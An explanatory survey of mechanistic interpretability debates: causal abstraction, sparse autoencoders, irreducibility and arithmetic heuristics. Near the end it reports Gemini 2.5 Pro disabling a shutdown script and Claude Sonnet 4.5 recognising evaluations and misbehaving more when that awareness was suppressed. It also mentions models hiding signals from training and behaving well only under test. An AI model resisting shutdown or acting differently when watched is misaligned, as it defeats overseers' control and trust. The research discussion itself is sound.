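### Predicting a single output

In these studies, predictions based on features work best for averages, such as the mean change in an activity's rating or the trait score of a retrained model. The effect on a single output is harder to predict, as the two features for "green" show.

Gradients gave the best predictions for single prompts. The method multiplies the planned change in an activation by how strongly the output responds to small changes in it, the same kind of estimate that Arora and colleagues used to find important neurons. When Guo and colleagues ablated individual features, this estimate correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was one, depending on the model. A linear probe was right in only 17% to 35%, partly because it used only the last token and so often predicted no change, which counted as a miss.

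In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a standard search ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The gradient came close to predicting both results. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates them but is not a separate test.

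A gradient forecast, however, uses the network's full low-level state rather than a feature-level description, because computing the gradient requires running the whole network forwards and then backwards on the prompt. The forecast also becomes less accurate as the change gets larger. When Guo and colleagues steered as strongly as a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient almost always predicted the sign of the effect correctly, but at five times that strength its estimate of the effect's size was usually off by more than half.

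## Why several descriptions can predict equally well

Two networks can learn the same task, give the same answers and still seem to work differently inside. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms for doing so, both of which start by placing the numbers on circles. Nanda and colleagues had already used angles on a circle to explain how a network does this kind of task.

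The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found, adds the two numbers' angles. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines cut the disc into slices. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

On a 12-hour clock face, each hour takes up 30 degrees. For 2 + 4, the numbers are at 60 and 120 degrees, and their midpoint is at 90 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. For 11 + 7, which also gives 6, the numbers are at 330 and 210 degrees, and their midpoint is at 270 degrees, halfway to the edge. The two midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Doubling either midpoint's angle gives 180 degrees, the position of 6.

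For one circle with frequency $k$ and $w = 2\pi k/59$, the logits for a possible answer $c$ are

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the same for every $c$, so both formulas normally rank the same answer highest. The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the 12-hour face, 3 + 9 and 1 + 7 have the same midpoint, the centre, but different answers. The pizza network avoids this failure by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

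### Telling the two algorithms apart

The formulas give the same answer but differ in how strongly they predict the network will favour it. Zhong and colleagues used this difference and two others to compare two networks. They identified the one with ordinary attention as a clock and the one with fixed attention as a pizza.

| Test | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
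| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two numbers' embeddings affect the output in the same way. In a pizza network they should have the same effect, because the network uses only the sum of the embeddings. A clock network multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

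Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference $a-b$ between the two numbers. It is the typical spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. A score near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts.

When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula explained 75%. Either formula is enough to predict the network's answer, but predicting the logits or the effect of removing circles requires the correct one.

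Later research disputes that there are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded trained networks of both types from Zhong and colleagues' repository. They studied neurons with the same frequency as a group rather than one at a time. In both types of network, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints. The groups in both types also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a pattern thought to distinguish the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

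*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one of the networks, a group of neurons with frequency 15 favours roughly every fourth answer, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Other groups favour answers at other spacings, and the correct answer is the only one that every group favours.

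The networks share the disc, but their gradients still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues measured. The networks may therefore count as one algorithm if a description covers only what their neurons receive, and as two if it also covers how the output responds to each input.

### A proof that any algorithm can match

Interchange interventions are supposed to settle which algorithm a network uses. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that they cannot do so by themselves. Causal abstraction requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for one among rotations. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible map at each layer. They then make five assumptions:

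1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
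5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, with a perfect score on all interchange interventions.

The proof puts the algorithm's answers into the map. Suppose the task is "(p and q) or r", and the algorithm has a variable for "p and q". The map gives each input an identity number, such as 17 for 0, 0, 0 and 42 for 1, 1, 0, with that number repeated in every coordinate. One coordinate stands for "p and q", which works because the input's number is enough to look up whether "p and q" is true.

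Now take 0, 0, 0 as the base and 1, 1, 0 as the source. The swap puts 42 in the coordinate for "p and q" and leaves 17 in the others. No input produces this combination, so the map may translate it back into any unused activation. The algorithm outputs "true" after the swap, and by the third assumption some activation makes the network output "true" as well, so the map uses that one. By the first assumption, there are always unused activations left. The match is therefore perfect even if the network never computes "p and q".

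The assumptions are fairly mild. ReLU can give two inputs the same activation, which would violate the second assumption, but Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost never do this. The third can fail because some language models cannot output certain tokens, though this seems rare.

### Learning the maps in practice

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. So Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible networks to act as maps and compared them with rotations.

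They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With rotations, the algorithm that computes both equalities matched the network much less well in the third layer, as in the original study. With the more flexible maps, it matched almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer seemed to show where the network stores the equalities. The most flexible maps scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

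In the second task, the indirect-object task, the model has to give the name that appears only once. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues matched it to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models, which never learned the task. This is possible because the score is based on runs with a swap, and after a swap the map determines the activation that the rest of the network receives.

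One exception was the algorithm that stores the first object's identity in the equality task. It scored about 50%, no better than chance, with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,280,000 examples, the algorithm scored at most 55% even on those same examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, the algorithm scored over 99% on them. This suggests that the map had enough capacity to memorise the answers to the smaller set but not the larger one.

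The theorem's construction needs a lot of capacity because it treats every pair of base and source inputs separately. With 1,000 inputs, there are 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs, and the map needs a suitable activation for each. The activations chosen for different pairs need not resemble each other, so there may be no pattern to learn.

The trained network also makes the first object hard to recover. Sutter and colleagues found that, before the first layer, the closest pairs of inputs that do not agree on both equalities were about twice as far apart as the closest pairs that do. By the third layer, they were about 45 times as far apart. The network had not merged any of the inputs they checked, but it had pushed inputs with the same equalities so close together that they would be hard to tell apart with a map.

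### Putnam's and Searle's argument

The theorem revives an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, and a rock passes through three slightly different physical states as it warms up. If we count the rock's first and third states as A and its second as B, then on this view the rock has run the program.

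The usual reply is that the rock's mapping covers only what actually happened, whereas a computer would have done something else if its state had been different. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore required a system that implements a program to have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the program. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, because it tests what happens after interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem is a stronger version of the old argument, since the matches it produces also pass these tests.

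### Three ways to restrict the match

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers, too few to store a separate answer for each of a million combinations. The results for the largest Pythia model support this restriction. A flexible map matched the algorithm nearly perfectly throughout training, while the match for rotations improved roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

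Restricting the search to directions is circular if the aim is to find out whether networks store variables as directions, because such a search cannot find anything else. It is less circular if there are independent reasons to expect directions, such as that the next layer can read them easily. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their own intuition in favour of linear maps. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these linear maps may add something the model lacks.

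Another reply is to prefer simple maps and algorithms. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a complex probe can learn the answer itself. They proposed several ways to weigh accuracy against complexity but did not settle on one. But simplicity depends on the language of the description. Adding two angles takes one step in a description that records points by their angles, but four multiplications in one that uses horizontal and vertical positions. Choosing a language because it makes the favoured explanation simple would be circular. Basing the language on the operations that the network's layers perform would avoid this, though it still leaves open how much accuracy to give up for a simpler account.

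There is some evidence for preferring simpler descriptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite studies in which both people and neural networks learn in ways that favour short descriptions. If those findings hold, training is more likely to find a simple algorithm than a complex one.

The third reply is to require success on new inputs. The untrained models passed Sutter and colleagues' standard test, which used new sentences, but the names in those sentences had appeared in the map's training data. When the test used only new names, even the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, the flexible map still matched perfectly and rotations did reasonably well. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps. This is true of the first-object algorithm and of the test with new names, but not of Sutter and colleagues'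 other main results.

This reply is the least circular because the researcher does not decide whether the match succeeds, though they do decide which inputs belong to the task. Someone who tests new names assumes that names should not matter to the algorithm, and a network that treats rare names differently would fail the test even if the description were right for common ones. Success also doesn't guarantee that only one description fits, since two algorithms might both carry over to the new inputs.

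### An implementation that explains little

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's matches as real implementations. A researcher can use a match to control the network in the way the algorithm predicts, and they think a minimal definition of implementation should require no more than that. They don't accept that every implementation is a good explanation.

They illustrate this with two circuits for the equality task. The first is the usual algorithm, which checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. The second computes whether the left pair is equal and works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It never stores whether the right pair is equal, but this can be worked out from the two values it does store. For example, if the left pair is equal and the final answer is "yes", the right pair must be equal too.

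With a suitable map, this makes the first circuit an abstraction of the second, but the interventions are awkward. To make the second circuit behave as if the left pair were equal, an experimenter has to both set its first value to "equal" and replace the calculation of its second value with a test of whether the right pair is equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard see little reason to ask for more if the only goal is to explain this circuit's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. But researchers usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the first circuit, we would expect the same method to work with arrows. The second circuit gives less reason to expect this, because it has no separate step for judging the right pair that could be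 reused.

They therefore want explanations whose variables are native to how the system works, and they suggest that the right restrictions on maps may vary between systems and tasks. This means that the word "implements" means very little unless the researcher specifies which maps were allowed. Working out which variables are native to a network may require much of the understanding that the explanation was supposed to provide.

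### Different lists of features from the same network

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem, although researchers don't propose an algorithm in advance. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. TopK SAEs, which found the most true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, varied more between seeds than ordinary SAEs.

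The number of features in an SAE also affects which description it learns. Suppose a network represents a coloured shape by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for its colour and one for its shape, with three possible colours and three possible shapes. An SAE with six features can learn each colour and each shape, so a red square activates two features at strength 1. An SAE with nine features can instead learn each combination, so a red square activates one feature at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. If all feature directions have length 1, the usual penalty on total strength is 2 for the six-feature SAE and about 1.41 for the nine-feature SAE, so training favours the combinations even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

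In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in real SAEs. Some features in larger SAEs contained information that smaller ones had missed, while others combined simpler features. When they trained a second SAE on the first one's feature directions, a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger SAE therefore does more than add detail to a smaller one's list, and neither list is clearly the one the network itself uses.

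### Do subspace interventions create illusions?

Even the restriction to linear maps leaves room for disagreement about what a successful swap means. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that swapping activations along a direction can create an "interpretability illusion", in which a part of the network that normally does nothing starts to affect the output. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$:

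$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first unit holds $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always 0, so only the third contributes to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as a researcher would expect if that direction stored a copy of the input. The swap takes information from the first unit and passes it to the output through the second, though neither unit affects the output in a normal run.

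In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues tested for an illusion by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the next layer and checking whether the rest still worked. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the right answer. That unit fails too, because the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5.

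This result holds only if the remaining part of the direction keeps its reduced length. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescales it to length 1. With rescaling, the swap gives 5 for both the third unit and the supposedly illusory direction. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling.

Rejecting swaps that produce unnatural activations does not help either, because swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. A simple ablation does separate them. Setting the first two units to 0 leaves the output unchanged, while setting the third to 0 makes the output 0.

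Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. In the indirect-object task, the directions found in GPT-2's MLP layers changed the answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues relied on the change in the logit difference, which can be large even when no answers change. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the same name. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only produce one particular answer.

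These objections weaken the case that illusions are common in language models, but the toy network still shows that a successful swap may not reveal the normal mechanism. The disagreement is partly about which question a description should answer. Both directions correctly predict what happens after a swap, so someone who wants to control the output can use either, but only the third unit explains how the network copies its input when nobody intervenes.

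### Choosing between explanations

When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers can look for a case where their predictions differ. Zhong and colleagues did this by comparing logits as well as answers. The ablation in the toy network also provides such a case for the two directions, because only one explanation predicts that the first two units are unnecessary.

If an explanation depends on a learned map, researchers can repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. A perfect score on the trained Pythia model is weak evidence for the explanation when the untrained one also gets a perfect score, but stronger evidence when only the trained model succeeds with new names. Researchers can also compare maps of increasing flexibility. In Pythia, simpler maps began to work as training went on, which the score for the most flexible map would not have shown.

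Researchers can train SAEs with several seeds and sizes and check which features keep appearing. Those features are less likely to be accidents of one training run. They could still reflect a bias that all the runs share, such as the preference for combined features in the coloured-shapes example, so researchers also need to test how they affect the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard add that how good an explanation is depends on what its users want to know and do. Suppose two feature lists predict a network equally well, one with separate features for colours and shapes and the other with a feature for each combination. An engineer who wants to suppress everything red would do better with the separate features, because that requires changing one feature instead of three combinations. The list of combinations is more convenient for suppressing only red squares.

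## Whether complexity rules out useful coarse descriptions

A network can have several good descriptions, but some researchers doubt that any description of a very complex AI can forecast much of its behaviour. Their argument relies on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method finds its outcome with less work than running it step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that finding the state of such a system after a million steps requires calculating every step. A clock, by contrast, is reducible, because we can work out where the hour hand will be without counting every hour. Dividing a million by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so after a million hours the hand will be four hours ahead of where it started.

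### A rule with no known shortcut

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all update at once by the same rule. Each cell is 1 or 0, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours:

$$\text{new value} = \text{left} \oplus (\text{centre or right}),$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first five rows are:

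```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The middle column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, asked whether this column ever starts to repeat. It doesn't repeat in the first billion steps, but this doesn't prove that it never will. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (September 2026) rules out only the simplest kind of repetition, in which the column settles on a single value. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) leaves open another prize question, how much computation it takes to find a given cell of the column. Irreducibility is therefore still a conjecture even for this tiny rule.

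Some facts about rule 30 can be proved without simulating it. If a fair coin toss sets each cell in the first row, every later cell is 1 with probability one half. This is because a cell at step $t$ depends on the first-row cell $t$ places to its left only through a chain of $\oplus$ operations, so changing that first-row cell always flips the result. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states this theorem, but its proof relies on a lemma that fails when the two values being combined depend on each other. The theorem does not apply to the pattern that grows from a single 1.

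### Predictable summaries of complex patterns

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse versions of all 256 rules of this type. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, merged some of the possible block states, and checked whether a new rule predicted the merged states exactly, which is a form of closure. They succeeded for 240 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or a more fundamental reason.

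Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Its coarse version divides the row into blocks of three cells and records only whether each block is all 1s. After three steps, a block is all 1s only if it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s before, so the coarse pattern follows a very simple rule. A run of three or more 1s loses a cell at each end on every step, and no new runs that long form. A run of 101 cells therefore has three cells left after 49 steps, whatever happens around it.

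Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld take rule 110's ability to carry out any computation as proof that it is irreducible, but the fully predictable summary they found for it is trivial. It records whether a block of five cells reads 01010, a pattern that rule 110 never produces. They also describe a system in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows a simple rule. The whole system is irreducible, but its digits are easy to predict. This shows that an irreducible system can have a predictable coarse description, though the digits don't help anyone who wants to know about the letters.

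A coarse question can also be as hard as the full calculation. Because rule 110 can run any program, one can choose its first row so that a certain pattern appears only if a given program eventually stops, and no general method can tell whether programs stop. A yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI will ever deceive its users, is therefore not necessarily easy to answer. Knowing that a system's exact behaviour is irreducible is not enough to tell whether a particular summary of it is predictable.

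### The argument against detailed study

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, applies irreducibility to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Its argument has four steps:

1. An advanced AI interacting with its environment will probably be computationally irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be.
2. The only way to find out exactly what an irreducible system will do is to run it in that environment.
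3. Studying the AI's internal workings in detail is therefore unlikely to give efficient forecasts of its behaviour in new environments.
4. Coarse models based on roughly correct principles can give robust forecasts, but only of limited scope.

For example, ecologists can roughly predict the overall mix of trees in a forest even when they can't predict which species will fill a particular gap in the canopy.

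The first premise rests on an analogy with biology, and the essay offers no proof. One commenter objects that irreducibility is all or nothing, whereas real systems vary in how hard they are to predict. The argument about the environment is more convincing, because nobody can list in advance every situation an AI will meet. But this limits every forecasting method, including trial runs, which may differ from real use in ways that matter.

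The essay also cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain, as a warning. Beren, another commenter, has worked in neuroscience and replies that the project may just have been badly managed. Researchers also have far better access to a network than neuroscientists have to a brain, and they can repeat experiments on exact copies. The essay's author answers that better access does not remove irreducibility. That is true, but better access does let researchers test many coarse descriptions quickly.

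The second premise is true by definition, as long as it includes the word "exactly". Running a model also often takes little compute, but it may be unsafe, since testers who want to know whether a model would deceive them if it could have to give it an opportunity that it treats as real.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A commenter named Erik argues that the third step does not follow from the second. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a very strong chess program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. If researchers studied an unfamiliar network in detail and found that it searches through possible moves and gives high values to winning positions, they could make a rough guess, before it had played a game, that it would play well.

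A record of AlphaZero's past games would support the same forecast with less effort. Internal evidence is more valuable when past behaviour is a poor guide, for example if a model behaves well only during tests.

Another commenter, Beth, says that the argument proves too much, because people are at least as complex as today's AI, yet knowing someone's goals and habits lets us make many useful predictions about them. The author agrees, and says that the main point was how hard it is to read intentions from a brain. Elsewhere in the comments, the author says that detailed study yields useful information slowly, which is a weaker claim than saying it yields none.

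The author defends the third step by comparing deception to sex drive. Biologists learned from behaviour, not from genes, that evolution gave animals a drive to mate rather than a direct desire for as many descendants as possible. The drive probably depends on many interacting genes. If deception is spread through a network in the same way, its internal signs will be hard to find. Whether it is spread out this way is an empirical question, and the evidence on other behaviours is mixed. A single variable for a city's country helped predict Llama's errors on unfamiliar prompts, but tools that read activations did not help Claude predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

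Another objection is that the author sometimes asks for predictions that are likely to hold in new environments and sometimes for predictions that are guaranteed to hold. No science outside fundamental physics offers that guarantee. Coarse models often work well under new conditions in chemistry but often do not in ecology, and irreducibility does not show whether neural networks are more like chemistry or ecology in this respect.

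### Working down from high-level properties

Hendrycks and Hiscott reach a similar conclusion without relying on irreducibility. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that researchers should study AI as meteorologists study weather, by starting with large-scale patterns instead of molecules. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns.

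One of their arguments is that if a paragraph could explain a whole leading model, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is weaker against short explanations of single behaviours, which need to cover only a small part of what the weights contain.

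They also argue that compression loses unusual cases, where simple rules fail and risks often arise. This is a serious problem for any feature-level description, including those in their own approach, because a single direction for honesty leaves out even more detail than a circuit does.

Their third argument is that the field has a poor record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

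Researchers who study mechanisms have replied that they too are looking for larger patterns. A commenter on the 2022 essay points out that these researchers usually work with features and circuits, which are already coarser than neurons. A 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, expresses the hope that structures such as families of related features will make enormous numbers of features manageable. The two camps therefore disagree more about whether to build coarse descriptions from smaller parts than about whether to use them.

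### Useful without being complete

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind accepted much of the criticism in December 2025. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that nearly complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach. Its reasons include superposition, self-repair, the persistent error in SAE reconstructions, and the growing number of models that work over many steps with outside tools. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on new kinds of input, but this prediction turned out to be mostly false.

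The team recommends choosing a measurable task, trying the simplest methods first and judging every method by its results. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but often recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, found from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete, but the intervention still revealed something that the ordinary tests had missed. The steering may have had side effects, so the 8% does not predict how often the model misbehaves in normal use.

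In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and predicted that a clearer prompt would stop the behavior. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The team made this successful prediction from a coarse description in ordinary language, without studying activations.

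*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical reply, argues that task scores will crowd out understanding. It says that examining a model's internals takes extra work, but reviewers compare methods that do this with methods that don't, so only research that scores well survives.

### The case for full understanding

Gao, who led OpenAI's work on large SAEs, defends the older goal of mechanistic understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares it to a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program's internal state instead of guessing from its output. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail, which matters if future AI is very different from today's.

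Gao's evidence is that circuits have become simpler. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Newer circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about six channels and neurons. But the newer circuits come from models that OpenAI specially trained with nearly all their weights set to zero, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and says there is a long way to go before it could explain the company's most powerful models. Gao also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise.

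One commenter thinks full understanding is impossible because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no person can understand all of it. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. This difficulty already arises in proofs about small networks when they have to allow for the worst possible unexplained error.

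Another commenter replies that the pragmatic approach also has a limit, because developers who use a signal from a model's activations to decide how to train it may teach the model to hide that signal. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

### When behaviour rests on many small rules

Complexity would be a bigger obstacle if a behaviour depended on thousands of special-purpose rules with no shared principle. Suppose there are 1,000 rules, each covering different cases. If they all cover the same number of cases, a description that includes 100 of them is right 10% of the time. If instead the second rule covers half as many cases as the first, the third covers a third as many, and so on, a description that includes the top 100 is right 69% of the time. Reaching 95% still takes nearly 700 rules.

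Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in how language models do arithmetic. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Interchange interventions and probes showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and that MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 96%, and about 200 neurons in each later layer were enough for nearly all the effect.

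Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes the model more likely to output numbers in that range. Others respond to whether a number is even, or to its remainder after division.

Rough rules like these can together pick out an exact answer. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes even results, and a third promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three. If a fourth neuron promotes results from 140 to 160, the number with the most support is 158, the right answer.

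A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such rule. This standard is fairly loose, because a neuron counted as a match if its strongest activations overlapped with the rule's cases by at least 60%. Ablation provides better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applies to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other sums. The researchers could also tell from the numbers in a sum which neurons it would depend on.

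The rules were less helpful for explaining mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. A description can therefore identify the important parts of a mechanism and still predict its failures poorly.

For many purposes, a much shorter description works well. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 2,520 multiplication problems in three formats. The description "it multiplies correctly" was right for 97% of the problems in Python code, 75% in ordinary symbols and 65% in word problems. The small rules matter most in the cases where this description fails.

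### Whether the bag has a hidden order

Later research suggests the rules may be more orderly than they seemed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B has separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds circuit, where it indicates that the first digit is 9. A neuron for even results belongs to the units circuit. If most of the rules fit this pattern, a short account of how the model works out each digit could replace a list of thousands of rules. The evidence so far is only a small exploratory analysis of the top 20 neurons per circuit in each of ten layers.

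Naganna and colleagues found that many of the same neurons are important for arithmetic whether it is written in symbols, code or words. They took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and at least 80% of failed multiplications, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. But both runs involve the same numbers, and the model has already computed the answer by the later layers of the successful run, so the copied activations may carry the finished answer.

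The labels for these neurons are also less stable than the neurons. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the sets overlapped considerably. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories, so the rules may partly reflect what people find easy to recognise. They also studied models that represent a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that processes one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

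Naganna and colleagues list several rival accounts of arithmetic in language models. In one, the model estimates the rough size of the answer along one path and works out the finer detail along another. In another, it stores numbers as points on a geometric shape and adds them using trigonometry. These accounts may be partial views of the same computation, since a neuron that responds to a range of results could belong to the rough-size path. To help choose between them, researchers could compare how well each account predicts which new sums a model gets wrong.
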